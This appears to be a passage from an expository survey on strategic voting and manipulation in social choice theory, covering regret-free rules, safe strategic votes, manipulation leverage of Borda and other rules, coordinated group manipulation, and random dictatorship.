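Under the ordinary median, only the 16 single-peaked rankings never give a voter a reason to lie. With both fixed ballots at 3, 44 rankings never do, including all 24 that put 3 first, so the ordinary median is more manipulable by inclusion. But a voter must know both of the other ballots to manipulate the ordinary median safely, while with the fixed ballots at 3 she may need to know only one.

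A group that publishes its members' votes as they come in should care more about the rankings for which lying could ever help, because the last voters will know nearly all the other votes. The RAT-degree is more relevant when ballots are secret and there are no polls.

### Regret after the result

*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2022) considers what a voter can infer once she sees who has won. She regrets her honest vote if a different vote would have been at least as good for her against every combination of the other voters' ballots that could have produced that result, and better against at least one. A rule is regret-free if no honest voter ever regrets her vote.

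For tops-only rules, never giving a voter reason to regret honesty is the same as strategy-proofness. Suppose that a voter who names *p* gets *w*, but could have elected *v*, which she prefers, by naming *s*. Another voter with the same first choice ranks *w* last. If she names *p* against the same ballots, she gets *w* too. When she sees *w* win, she knows that naming *s* could not have given her anything worse and might have given her *v*, so she regrets her honesty. With three or more alternatives, the only onto, tops-only rules without regret are dictatorships, so plurality, the median and the status-quo rule all fail the criterion.

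Rules that use whole rankings can do better. A maxmin rule finds each alternative's lowest position on any ballot and elects the alternative whose lowest position is highest. If two voters rank *a-c-b* and *b-c-a*, it elects the compromise *c*. The first voter might wish she had reported *a-b-c*. That would have elected *a* if the other voter had ranked *c-a-b*, but it would have elected *b*, her last choice, against *b-c-a*. If ties go to *c*, her truthful ballot elects *c* in both cases, so she can't tell from the result which ballot the other voter cast and has no reason to regret telling the truth.

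Arribillaga and colleagues show that a maxmin rule with a fixed tie-breaking order is regret-free exactly when *n* is at least *m* − 1 or divides *m* − 1. The veto rule with such an order is regret-free exactly when *n* is at least *m* − 1, and it is NOM under the same condition. It then meets both standards despite its low RAT-degree, because a voter learns less from seeing the winner than from knowing particular ballots. The Borda count is NOM but not regret-free.

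### When like-minded voters also lie

A voter may know everyone's preferences and still not know who else will lie. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, study this risk for voters who share a ranking and could all tell the same lie, but cannot coordinate. Their main example uses the Borda count with 94 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| *a-b-c* | 17 |
| *a-c-b* | 15 |
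| *b-a-c* | 18 |
| *b-c-a* | 16 |
| *c-a-b* | 14 |
| *c-b-a* | 14 |

If everyone votes honestly, *b* wins with 99 points, against 96 for *a* and 87 for *c*. Each of the 17 voters who rank *a-b-c* can move a point from *b* to *c* by reporting *a-c-b*. If between four and eight of them do this, *a* wins, but if ten or more do, *c* wins, which is their last choice. Slinko and White call this overshooting and describe such a vote as unsafe.

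The 15 voters who rank *a-c-b* do not face this danger. If at least 13 of them report *c-a-b*, *c* wins instead of *b*. If fewer do, *b* still wins, and they lose nothing because *b* is their last choice.

A lie can also fail because too few people tell it. In a Borda election with 41 voters and five alternatives, *b* wins if everyone votes honestly. Ten of the voters rank *d-a-b-e-c* and can help *a* by reporting *a-d-e-b-c*. If at least eight of them do so, *a* wins. If only two to six do so, *b* loses enough points that *c*, their last choice, wins.

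Slinko and White prove that every onto, non-dictatorial rule for three or more alternatives sometimes allows a safe strategic vote in this sense. Part of the proof converts a case of undershooting into one where a strategic vote is safe. Suppose six of the ten voters truly rank *a-d-e-b-c*, the other four still rank *d-a-b-e-c*, and ties go to *a*. Then *c* wins when everyone is honest. If any one of the four instead reports *a-d-e-b-c*, *a* wins, and *a* still wins if the other three do the same.

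## How much stronger is a lie than an honest vote?

A voter's ranking does not show how much she would gain from a lie, even one that cannot backfire. Suppose she ranks *a-b-c-d* and can change the winner from *d* to *c* by lying. She gains a lot if she likes *a*, *b* and *c* almost equally but dreads *d*, and almost nothing if she finds *c* and *d* almost equally bad. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so any measure based on rankings alone needs a substitute for the strength of her preferences.

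### Gains in ranking positions

The simplest substitute is to count how many places the winner rises in the liar's true ranking. Nurmi's *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences* gives an example with 17 voters and a runoff between the two alternatives with the most first places. Eight voters rank *a-b-c*, five *c-a-b* and four *b-c-a*. If everyone votes honestly, *a* and *c* reach the runoff and *c* wins by 9 to 8. If two of the eight put *b* first instead, *b* replaces *c* in the runoff and loses to *a*. The two liars get their first choice instead of their last, a rise of two places. One liar is enough if a tie between *b* and *c* for a place in the runoff is broken in favour of *b*.

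Campbell and Kelly (2009), in *Gains from manipulating social choice rules*, rate a rule by the largest such rise at any profile. They find that this maximum can be small for a non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners only if one voter has a great deal of power.

The measure is less useful for choosing between common rules. Under plurality, a voter cannot elect her favourite by voting for another alternative, so at best she replaces her last choice with her second, a rise of *m* − 2 places. The Borda count has the same limit, because an honest ballot already gives her first choice the largest possible lead over her last. With five alternatives, the limit is three places under both rules, though the importance of a three-place rise can vary greatly between voters.

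Campbell and Kelly (2014), in *Breadth of loss due to manipulation*, instead count how many people a manipulation can harm. If a rule is efficient and elects the majority winner whenever there is one, that number can reach (*n* − 1)/2 of *n* voters, or 500 of 1,001.

### Getting the same result with honest votes

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, ask how many extra honest votes would help a voter as much as her best lie. Suppose she can either cast a false ballot or vote honestly and add *k* honest voters with the same ranking as hers. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest *k* such that, in every profile with *n* voters, adding *k* or more of these voters gives her an outcome she likes at least as much as the best she could get by lying. A rule with leverage 0 is therefore strategy-proof.

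If she ranks the outcome with the copies at least as high as the other, she is at least as well off with it, however strong her preferences are.

A voter might get real copies of her ballot by driving like-minded neighbours to the polls, and a shareholder can get them by buying more shares. If recruiting that many supporters is easier than studying the other voters and working out the best lie, the voter should recruit. The idea comes from auction theory. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed in 1996 that, under standard assumptions, a seller of one item earns at least as much from a simple auction with one extra bidder as from the best possible auction without that bidder.

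Berker and colleagues illustrate the definition with four alternatives. With 13 voters, their example is:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | *a-b-c-d* |
| 1 | *d-a-b-c* |
| 3 | *b-c-d-a* |
| 3 | *c-d-a-b* |
| 5 | *d-c-b-a* |

Ties go to *d* first, then *a*, *b* and *c*. If everyone is honest, *d* wins the Borda count with 27 points to 26 for *c*. Under instant runoff, *a* drops out first and *c* second, and *d* then beats *b* by 9 to 4. The first voter can make *c* win under either rule by reporting *c-a-b-d*. Under Borda, *c* then gets 28 points to 27 for *d*. Under instant runoff, *a* and *b* drop out, and *c* beats *d* by 7 to 6.

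Now suppose she votes honestly and adds copies of her ballot:

| Honest copies added | Borda winner | Instant-runoff winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | *d* | *d* |
| 2 to 8 | *c* | *d* |
| 9 to 11 | *a* | *d* |
| 12 or more | *a* | *a* |

Under Borda, each copy gives *c* one point and *d* none, so two copies match the lie. Under instant runoff, the copies count for *a* or, once *a* has dropped out, for *b*. They never count for *c*, which drops out, and its ballots transfer to *d*. She must add 12 copies, or *n* − 1, before her ballot and the copies form a majority and elect *a*.

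The definition includes the words "or any larger number" because extra honest votes can hurt the people who cast them. In another example from the paper, with 27 voters and five alternatives, a lie under instant runoff gets one voter her third choice. With two to six copies of her honest ballot, her second choice wins, but with eight to 18, her last choice wins. Her first choice is certain to win only with 20 or more.

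### The leverage of common rules

| Rule | Leverage | 1,001 voters, five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | *m* − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | ⌈(*n* − 1)/2⌉ | 500 |
| Minimax | about (*m* − 2)*n*/(*m* − 1) | about 750 |
| Instant runoff | *n* − 1 | 1,000 |
| Black's rule | *n* − 1 | 1,000 |
| Veto rule | infinite | infinite |

To see where plurality's 500 comes from, suppose one voter ranks *a-b-c-d-e*, 500 voters name *b*, 500 name *c*, and *c* wins ties. She elects her second choice by naming *b*. If she votes honestly, she and her copies all name *a*, which needs 501 votes to win, so it takes 500 copies besides her own vote. She never needs more than 500. If her lie can change the winner, the alternative that wins when she votes honestly has at most half of the votes, because she did not name it and the alternative her lie would elect is at most one vote behind.

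The voter's lie gives *b* only one more vote, as another honest supporter of *b* would. Its leverage is high under plurality because honest voters who share her preferences cannot help *b*, the compromise she can elect by lying.

Borda's leverage is low because a second or third choice also earns points from honest copies. Suppose she wants *x* to beat *y*. Her honest ballot already puts *x* at least one point ahead of *y*, and no ballot can put it more than *m* − 1 points ahead. A lie therefore gains *x* at most *m* − 2 points on *y*. Each honest copy gains it at least one, so *m* − 2 copies always suffice.

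Three extra copies of an honest ballot can be necessary with 1,001 voters and five alternatives. Suppose two voters rank *b-c-a-d-e*, and another 998 have *a* and *b* in the top two places, half with *a* first and half with *b* first. Then *b* leads *a* by four points before the last voter casts her ballot. If she moves *b* to the bottom of her ranking, *a* draws level and wins if the tie-breaker favours it. If she votes honestly, ranking *a-b-c-d-e*, *b* still leads by three, and each extra copy of her ballot closes the gap by only one point.

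The veto rule has no finite leverage. Suppose everyone ranks *a* first and *b* second, and *b* wins ties. One voter can elect *a* by putting *b* last, but adding copies of that voter's honest ballot never breaks the tie, because neither *a* nor *b* is last on it.

### Why the best scoring rule is Borda or plurality

Scoring rules give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, which we can scale so that first place earns 1 and last place earns 0. Suppose a voter wants A to beat B and ranks A just above B, in places that differ by *g* points. A lie can improve A's margin over B by up to 1 − *g* points, while each extra copy of her honest ballot improves it by *g*. She may therefore need 1/*g* − 1 extra copies to match the lie.

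The *m* − 1 gaps between consecutive places add up to 1. Under Borda they are all equal. Otherwise, at least one is smaller than 1/(*m* − 1) and allows a lie worth more than *m* − 2 copies of the honest vote. Honest copies can also succeed by electing an alternative the voter likes even better, which is why plurality has finite leverage although all its gaps below first place are zero.

Berker and colleagues prove that no other scoring rule has lower leverage than both Borda and plurality when the number of voters is a multiple of four. Borda has lower leverage than plurality if *m* − 2 is less than (*n* − 1)/2, as it is in most public elections. Plurality is better when a few voters choose among many alternatives. With six judges and 20 contestants, for example, plurality has a leverage of 3 and Borda 18. Plurality is also better for a search engine that combines the results of a few algorithms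 (the voters) to rank thousands of web pages (the alternatives).

### The price of following majorities

Plurality, Minimax, instant runoff and Black's rule all elect any alternative that more than half the voters rank first. This property keeps the rules' leverage at or below *n* − 1, because a voter with that many copies is in the majority. It also keeps their leverage from being low.

The lower bound requires only a weak version of majority rule. If the ballots contain just two different rankings, the rule must elect the first choice of the more common one. For an odd number of voters, every anonymous rule with this property has a leverage of at least (*n* − 1)/2. To see why this holds for 1,001 voters, first consider 1,500 voters, of whom 500 rank *a-b-c*, 500 *b-c-a* and 500 *c-a-b*, with any other alternatives lower down. Whichever alternative wins, at least one group gets neither its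 first nor its second choice. Suppose the *a-b-c* group is one that doesn't.

Removing 499 members of that group leaves 1,001 voters. If the remaining member reports *b-c-a*, 501 voters submit that ranking and 500 submit *c-a-b*, so *b* wins. If she votes honestly and adds 499 copies of her ballot, the result is the original 1,500 ballots, where she gets neither *a* nor *b*. So she needs to add at least 500 copies.

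The bound applies to every rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Some of these rules depend only on which alternative wins each head-to-head vote, not on the margins. If they also treat all alternatives alike before breaking ties, their leverage is at least *n* − 2. Black's rule uses the Borda count unless there is a Condorcet winner, and this exception raises the leverage from 3 to 1,000 in the table.

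Borda avoids the bound because it can reject a majority's first choice. If three voters rank *a-b-c* and two rank *b-c-a*, *b* wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five voters rank *a* first. Many people would consider this worse than an occasional successful lie. Berker and colleagues accept a fundamental trade-off. In their view, a rule that limits the advantage of lying has to use the whole electorate's ballots, not just the majority's.

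The number of voters matters even more if everyone can recruit supporters. Suppose each voter may either lie or vote honestly and have *k* copies of her ballot added. Under Borda with *k* = *m* − 2, a voter does at least as well by voting honestly as by lying, whatever the others do, because their extra ballots do not raise the number of copies she needs.

Under a rule that follows majorities, there may be no *k* large enough to prevent lying. Let three voters rank *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*. If all three are honest, there are *k* + 1 ballots of each kind, and at least one voter gets her third choice or worse. Suppose she is the first voter. If she gives up her *k* extra copies and reports *b-c-a*, that ranking has a majority, with *k* + 2 ballots against *k* + 1 for *c-a-b*, and she gets *b*, her second choice.

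### A lower bound for every anonymous rule

No anonymous, onto rule can improve on Borda's guarantee. Berker and colleagues prove that if such a rule has a leverage of at most *K* for every number of voters, then *K* is at least *m* − 2. For anonymous rules, this extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which excludes only *K* = 0.

Both conditions matter. A dictatorship has leverage 0 but is not anonymous. A rule that runs the Borda count on three fixed alternatives and ignores any others has leverage 1, but it is not onto when there are more than three alternatives.

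The proof first lets ballots have fractional weights, which is possible because the bound holds for electorates of every size. If we replace some ballots with ballots that all give another ranking and have *K* + 1 times the total weight, the outcome cannot get worse according to that ranking.

The next step uses cyclic profiles, in which all voters list the alternatives in the same order around a circle but may start at different points. With three alternatives, the rankings are *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*. The possible mixtures of these rankings form a triangle with one ranking at each corner. At the *a-b-c* corner, *a* wins. On the opposite side, where nobody ranks *a* first, *a* cannot win. The same holds for *b* and *c* at their own corners and opposite sides. Sperner's lemma, a theorem about labelling the points of a subdivided triangle, then implies that the regions where *a*, *b*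 and *c* win all meet at some point. A similar argument works for any number of alternatives.

Near such a meeting point, small changes in the ballots can decide between any two alternatives. For each pair *x* and *y*, the proof gives every ranking a number that measures how strongly it favours *x* over *y*. Under Borda, this number is the difference between their points. The limit *K* implies that an honest ballot from a voter who prefers *x* to *y* must favour *x* over *y* at least 1/(*K* + 1) times as strongly as the ballot that does so most.

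Now compare *a* with *b*, *b* with *c*, and so on around the circle, ending with the last alternative against *a*. Because the regions meet at one point, these numbers cancel out for each ranking after suitable scaling. For example, the Borda ballot *a-b-c-d* gives differences of 1, 1, 1 and −3. In general, such a ranking agrees with *m* − 1 of the comparisons and opposes one, so a single difference must balance *m* − 1 others. Each of the others has at least 1/(*K* + 1) of the maximum strength, and the opposing one has at most the maximum. Hence *K* + 1 is at least *m* − 1, which gives the bound. (The full proof chooses the ranking's starting point so that differences in scale between pairs do not affect this step.)

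Berker and colleagues found the proof through repeated exchanges with the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol, then substantially rewrote it for clarity.

Borda's leverage is exactly *m* − 2, so it is optimal among anonymous, onto rules whose leverage does not grow without limit as more people vote. Small modifications of Borda can be optimal too, because they can have the same leverage. The theorem does not exclude rules whose leverage grows slowly, for example like √*n*, and nobody yet knows whether an attractive rule of this kind exists.

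### Can the least leverage go with frequent manipulation?

Leverage describes the worst profile, which may rarely occur, and a rule with low leverage may still often be manipulable. Nurmi summarises counts by Fuad Aleskerov and Eldeniz Kurbanov in which the Borda count is among the most often manipulable rules when there are few voters and alternatives, while Black's rule has the lowest share of manipulable profiles for most numbers of voters. Yet Black's rule has higher leverage than the Borda count.

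Berker and colleagues reply that the two measures answer different questions, because the share of manipulable profiles does not show what a voter could have achieved in those profiles with additional honest votes. They add that the share depends on an assumed distribution of preferences, whereas leverage sets a limit that holds at every profile. They suggest combining the approaches by calculating average leverage on recorded ballots or under a realistic model of preferences.

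Their reply justifies leverage as a separate measure, but not as the only basis for choosing a rule. A Borda voter who knows the other ballots can often find a useful lie without giving anything up. If she cannot recruit three honest supporters, she has no reason to tell the truth just because they would have helped her as much as the lie. Low leverage is a better argument for Borda when information is scarce and voters can increase their weight honestly, as shareholders can. Leverage differs from the RAT-degree, which measures what a voter must know before a lie is safe.

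Borda also does well when rules are compared on averages instead of the worst case. In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko propose measuring the average size of the smallest group that can manipulate a rule. They prove that, in large electorates, this average is greater under Borda than under any other scoring rule.

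## What changes when voters coordinate?

Voters who coordinate their lies can get a result they prefer, even when none of them could do so by lying alone. In the Roman Senate vote described earlier, if ties went to acquittal, one supporter of execution would gain nothing by switching to banishment, but two could make banishment win.

A group manipulation is a set of ballots that gives every member of a group an outcome she truly prefers to the one their honest ballots would produce, while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. Some members may still vote honestly. A rule is group strategy-proof if no group has a manipulation at any profile. Such a rule is also strategy-proof, because a group may have only one member. If it is onto, it is also efficient, because otherwise the group of all voters could sometimes switch to ballots that elect an alternative they all prefer.

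### When protection against one liar is enough

When voters may have any ranking of three or more alternatives, every strategy-proof onto rule is also group strategy-proof. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule has a dictator. A group cannot change the outcome unless she joins it, and she has no reason to join because she already gets her first choice.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, give a proof that does not use the theorem and also covers many smaller domains. Suppose a strategy-proof rule elects *x*, but a group whose members all prefer *y* could elect *y* by lying. Now suppose each member submits a new ranking that puts *y* first and keeps *x* above everything it was above before, except possibly *y*. By monotonicity, *x* still wins. But the group can elect *y* against the same outside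 ballots, so by the earlier argument for unanimity, *y* must also win when every member ranks it first, which contradicts *x* winning.

The proof works on any domain that contains the new rankings it needs. Le Breton and Zaporozhets call such domains rich. Even the three rankings *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b* form a rich domain.

If preferences are single-peaked and the median vote is 40, everyone who prefers some higher amount to 40 has a peak above 40 and already votes for more than 40. These voters cannot raise the median by changing their votes together.

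With separable preferences, however, a group can manipulate a strategy-proof rule. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) describe a case with three voters and three objects in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*. Suppose three residents vote on a stadium, a car park and a theatre, and each project needs two votes. Each resident gains 1 from each of two projects and loses 3 from the third, and each dislikes a different project. If they vote honestly, every project gets two votes, so the town builds all three and each resident gets −1. If they all vote against every project, the town builds nothing and each gets 0.

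The earlier proof fails here because it needs a ranking that the domain doesn't contain. The resident who dislikes the theatre prefers choosing no projects to choosing all three, and all three to the theatre alone. The proof needs a ranking that keeps this order and puts choosing no projects first, but such a ranking can't be separable. Under separable preferences, a resident whose first choice is no projects considers every project bad, and so must prefer the theatre alone to all three.

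### Will the members keep their agreement?

The residents' agreement is stable. If the others vote against everything, a resident who votes for her two favourite projects gives each project only one vote, so neither gets built. Barberà and colleagues call a joint lie credible if no member can gain by changing her own ballot once the others have cast theirs as agreed.

Voters have a reason to break other agreements. Suppose one vote is enough to build a project, and each resident gains 1 from her own project and loses 1 from each of the others. Honest voting again produces all three projects and leaves everyone with −1. The residents would all prefer to build nothing, but if they agree to vote for no projects, each can gain by voting for her own.

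Barberà and colleagues find that, with more than three voters and the same quota for every object, only quotas of 1 and *n* leave no group with a credible joint lie. These are also the quotas that make a rule obviously manipulable by a single voter when preferences need not be separable, so the rules that meet one standard fail the other. They add that a credible lie by the whole electorate is not necessarily a defect, since it can replace an inefficient outcome with one that everybody prefers.

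### Manipulations that a group can recognise

On the universal domain, group strategy-proofness excludes no onto rule for three or more alternatives that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has not already excluded. Rules still differ in how easily a group can notice an opportunity. Arribillaga and colleagues, in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study groups whose members know one another's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. For each joint ballot, such a group knows only its option set, which here means the outcomes that the outsiders could still bring about. A joint lie is an obvious group manipulation if one of these conditions holds:

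- Honest votes could produce some outcome that every member ranks below everything the lie could produce.
- The lie could produce some outcome that every member ranks above everything honest votes could produce.

For a single voter, this is the earlier definition of an obvious manipulation. Arribillaga and colleagues also show that, with at least three alternatives, a joint lie is obvious exactly when it would sometimes benefit every member of the group under every rule with the same option sets. The group therefore needs to know only the option sets to tell that the lie can benefit all its members.

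For example, suppose nine voters use plurality. Three members of a group rank *b-c-a* and two rank *c-b-a*. If they vote honestly, the four outsiders can all name *a* and elect it, though all five members like it least. If all five members name *b*, it is certain to win. A group of four could not guarantee a win for any alternative, because the five outsiders could elect a different one by agreeing on it.

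The status-quo rule has no obvious manipulation by a single voter, but a pair of voters can have one. Suppose the status quo is *a* and two voters rank *b-c-a* and *c-b-a*. Their honest ballots name different alternatives, so the vote cannot be unanimous and *a* wins. If both name *b*, it can win, and both prefer it to *a*.

### Why only dictatorships are safe

Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, with at least three alternatives, an onto, tops-only rule has no obvious group manipulation if and only if it is dictatorial. This fails with two alternatives, where parity rules have no obvious group manipulation but are not dictatorial.

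A tops-only rule with no obvious group manipulation must be efficient, because otherwise all the voters together could gain. The winner is therefore always somebody's first choice. The rule must also satisfy a veto condition, which extends Arribillaga and Bonifacio's test for single voters: if a group can veto *x*, then every joint ballot on which no member names *x* must veto it. Otherwise, the group's honest joint ballot could leave out *x* and still let *x* win. If all the members ranked *x* last, switching to a joint ballot that vetoes *x* would be an obvious manipulation.

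The rest of the proof shows that some of the winner's supporters can always force the result.

1. Suppose *a* wins. Consider every profile where *a* wins and all of its supporters are among those who name it now. Choose one with as few supporters as possible, and call them *K*. The voters outside *K* do not name *a* at that profile, yet it wins, so by the veto condition they can never veto it. Whatever other alternatives they name, some ballots from *K* must therefore elect *a*. Since no smaller set of supporters is enough, every member of *K* must name *a* on those ballots. So *a* wins whenever everyone in *K* names it and nobody else does.

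2. The supporters of two different winners must overlap, even if the two alternatives win at different profiles. Suppose *x* and *z* had separate supporters. By the first step, these would include separate groups *K* and *L* that can elect *x* and *z*. Let *K* name *x*, *L* name *z* and everyone else name a third alternative. Then *x* and *z* would both have to win.

3. If everyone in *K* names *a*, it wins whatever the others do. If some *z* won instead, all its supporters would be outside *K*. But *K* contains all the supporters of *a* at a profile where *a* wins, so by the second step the two sets must overlap.

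4. Now suppose a group wants to replace *a* with something that all its members prefer. None of them names *a*, so none belongs to *K*. The members of *K* continue to name *a*, and it still wins. The rule is therefore group strategy-proof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it has a dictator.

The second step does not hold under plurality. With nine voters, four can elect *a* if the others split three to two, and a different four can elect *b* in the same way.

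### How large must the group be?

An efficient, tops-only rule for at least three alternatives must be dictatorial even if we require protection only against groups of up to *n* − 1 voters. Arribillaga and colleagues show that protection against groups of up to *n* − 2 is possible without a dictator. They use an override rule, under which one designated voter decides unless all the others agree on a different alternative.

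If a group of at most *n* − 2 voters excludes the designated voter, she and another voter outside it can elect any alternative by both naming it, so the group cannot veto any alternative. But all *n* − 1 other voters together can manipulate obviously. Suppose some of them like *b* best, the rest like *c* best, and all rank *a* last. If they vote honestly, the designated voter can elect *a*, but if they all name *b*, then *b* is certain to win.

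The table gives the size of the smallest group that can have an obvious manipulation when there are at least three alternatives (or, for the quota rules, at least two objects).

| Rule | Smallest group | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak wins | 1 | 1 |
| Status-quo rule | 2 | 2 |
| Two-thirds quota for every object | ⌊*n*/3⌋ + 1 | 4 |
| Plurality | ⌈*n*/2⌉ | 5 |
| Ordinary median, odd *n* | (*n* + 1)/2 | 5 |
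| Majority vote on every object, odd *n* | (*n* + 1)/2 | 5 |
| Override rule | *n* − 1 | 8 |
| Dictatorship | none | none |

A larger number does not necessarily indicate a better rule. The override rule does well because it gives one voter nearly all the power.

For a median voter scheme, let *L* be the number of fixed ballots at the two lowest alternatives, *H* the number at the two highest, and *E* the number at either extreme. The scheme protects against groups of up to min(*L*, *H*, *E* + 1) voters. In the playground example, fixed ballots at 0, 0, 100 and 100 protect against pairs but not against groups of three. Suppose two members like 0 best, a third likes 100 best and all three like 20 least. If these three vote honestly, the other two members can elect 20 by both naming it, but if all three name 50, then 50 is certain to win. With at least four alternatives, no median scheme protects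 against groups of half the voters, but with three alternatives, some protect against any group smaller than two-thirds of the voters.

Under voting by quota, a group can have an obvious manipulation once it is large enough to force one object in or out. The size of the smallest such group is the rule's RAT-degree, which is the lowest value of min(*q*, *n* − *q* + 1) across all objects, where *q* is an object's quota and *n* is the number of voters. If even one object requires unanimity, the RAT-degree is 1 and the rule is open to manipulation by a single voter.

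### Why majority rules fail too

Voters who coordinate can still manipulate a rule that uses whole rankings if it always elects an alternative that more than half the voters rank first. Instant runoff has this property, as does every rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose nine voters form three equal groups with the rankings *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*, with any other alternatives ranked below these three. If *a* can win when everyone votes honestly, the last two groups, who both prefer *c* to *a*, can use their six votes to guarantee *c* by ranking it first. If *b* or *c* can win, another pair of groups can do the same for an alternative they both prefer. If anything else can win, everyone prefers *a* and can elect it by ranking it first.

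Any five of the six voters would be enough. No group of four could do it, because the five voters outside it could elect any alternative. When the number of voters *n* is odd, the smallest group with an obvious manipulation therefore has (*n* + 1)/2 members under every such rule. When *n* is even, it has *n*/2 or *n*/2 + 1 members, except in the case below. This measure is no help in choosing between plurality, instant runoff and Minimax when *n* is odd, although groups can manipulate these rules at very different rates on real rankings.

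The argument requires three groups that each contain fewer than half the voters. Four voters cannot form three such groups, because one group must have two members, which leaves only half the electorate in the other two. With four alternatives, a cycle of four different rankings produces the same problem, but with three alternatives the four-voter case is an exception.

Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, *t* for second and 0 for last. With four voters and three alternatives, Arribillaga and colleagues prove that no group has an obvious manipulation if and only if *t* is at least 1/2 and less than 2/3. The Borda count uses *t* = 1/2, so it meets this condition. In the examples below, ties go to the first alternative in alphabetical order.

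- If *t* is below 1/2, let two voters rank *a-b-c* and *b-a-c*. If the others rank *c-a-b* and *c-b-a*, *c* wins with 2 points against 1 + 2*t* for each rival. If the first two both report *a-b-c*, then *a* has 2 points from them alone. The outsiders can give *c* at most 2, so *c* can no longer win.

- If *t* is at least 2/3 but below 1, let three voters rank *b-a-c*. If the fourth ranks *a-c-b*, *a* wins with 3*t* + 1 points or on the tie-breaker. If one of the three reports *b-c-a* instead, *a* can get at most 2*t* + 1 points, fewer than the 3 that *b* already has. The lie therefore guarantees their first choice.

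- If *t* is 1, the rule is inefficient. If everyone ranks *b* first and *a* second, *a* wins on the tie-breaker.

Between these limits, three or more voters can never manipulate the rule together. If they all prefer *y* to the winner *x*, each honest ballot gives *y* at least 1 − *t* more points than *x*, so three such ballots give *y* a lead of more than 1 point. A single outsider can give *x* at most 1 point more than *y*, so *x* could not have won. Pairs and single voters can still gain at some profiles, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies, but they cannot recognise the opportunity from their option sets alone.

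The exception shows that some anonymous, efficient rules have no obvious group manipulations, but it covers only one size of election. It is still unknown which scoring rules qualify in general.

### How many voters does it usually take?

A group that knows the other ballots usually needs far fewer members. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) studies anonymous rules. It assumes that voters' rankings are independent and follow the same distribution, that every ranking has a positive probability, and that each alternative's chance of winning stays above some fixed level as the electorate grows.

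Under these assumptions, the critical group size is proportional to √*n*. If *c* is large enough, a group of *c*√*n* voters can almost certainly elect any alternative it chooses. For nearly all common rules, if *c* is small enough, almost certainly no group of that size can change the winner. The probability that a group can change the winner rises smoothly between these extremes. The threshold is proportional to √*n* because random vote totals typically vary by about that much, so changing a few times √*n* ballots is usually enough to make any given alternative win.

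Walsh's experiments with instant runoff agree with this estimate. A group of about √*n* voters who all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen alternative about half the time.

In an election with a million voters, √*n* is 1,000, but a group needs 500,000 members to have an obvious manipulation under plurality. The difference comes mostly from what the group knows. The smaller figure also measures only the power to change the result, while members of a real group must prefer the new winner too. √*n* is still the relevant scale, because the earlier rate for manipulation by up to *B* voters was *B*/√*n*.

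Electing the alternative with the lowest score is much harder. Xia finds that, under impartial culture and scoring rules other than the veto rule, a group's chance of being able to do this and benefit is proportional to (*B*/√*n*)^(*m*−1), until it levels off. With four alternatives, doubling the size of a small group therefore multiplies its chance of electing the last-placed alternative by about eight, but only roughly doubles its chance of manipulating the result in some way.

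The number of alternatives also affects how rules compare. In *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson find that scoring rules' resistance to manipulation is quite different with five or six alternatives than with the three or four that researchers usually study.

When there is a clear favourite, a much larger group of voters must coordinate to change the result. With a million voters and the earlier probabilities of 40% for *a* and 30% each for *b* and *c*, about 100,000 supporters of *c* would have to switch to *b* to defeat *a*. Xia shows that in such cases the chance of success remains exponentially small until the group reaches a fixed share of the electorate.

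## Do lotteries, sets of winners, output rankings or scores escape the theorem?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose exactly one winner without using chance. Lederer (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, notes that critics have often attacked this assumption. If one voter wants *a* and another wants *b*, choosing a single winner favours one voter or one alternative, which a coin toss or a declared tie avoids. A rule could also return a ranking of all the alternatives, or collect scores or approvals instead of rankings.

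### Random dictatorship

A lottery rule gives each alternative a probability of winning at every profile. A voter's ranking does not determine how she compares lotteries. If she ranks *a-b-c*, she may prefer *b* for certain to an even chance of *a* or *c*, or the reverse. The usual definition is therefore strict. A lottery rule is strategy-proof if no lie can raise a voter's expected utility for any utilities that fit her ranking. This means that no lie can raise the probability of her first choice, the combined probability of her top two, or that of any larger group at the top of her ranking.

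One lottery rule that passes this test is random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and elects her first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the alternative she named wins, so she has no reason to lie. If every voter has the same chance of being drawn, the rule is also anonymous and neutral. An efficient rule that picks a single winner without using chance cannot always be both.

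Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three alternatives, random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that are strategy-proof and efficient. An efficient lottery rule never gives an alternative any chance of winning if every voter prefers the same other one. Efficiency and honesty therefore again rule out any use of second choices. Lederer proves the theorem for any number of voters, and the main steps are short when there are two:

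1. Rearranging the ranking below her favourite cannot change the favourite's probability. Otherwise, a voter who cared about almost nothing else would submit whichever order gave her favourite the better chance.

2. Suppose voter 1 ranks *x* first and *y* second, and voter 2 ranks *y* first and *x* second. Both prefer *y* to every third alternative, so *x* and *y* share all the probability, say *p* for *x* and 1 − *p* for *y*. If voter 2 rearranges her ranking below *y*, then *y* keeps 1 − *p*. The third alternatives still get nothing, so *x* keeps *p*. If voter 1 now rearranges hers below *x*, *x* keeps *p* by the first step. Reversing the order of the two changes shows that *y* keeps 1 − *p* as well. Only the first choices matter.

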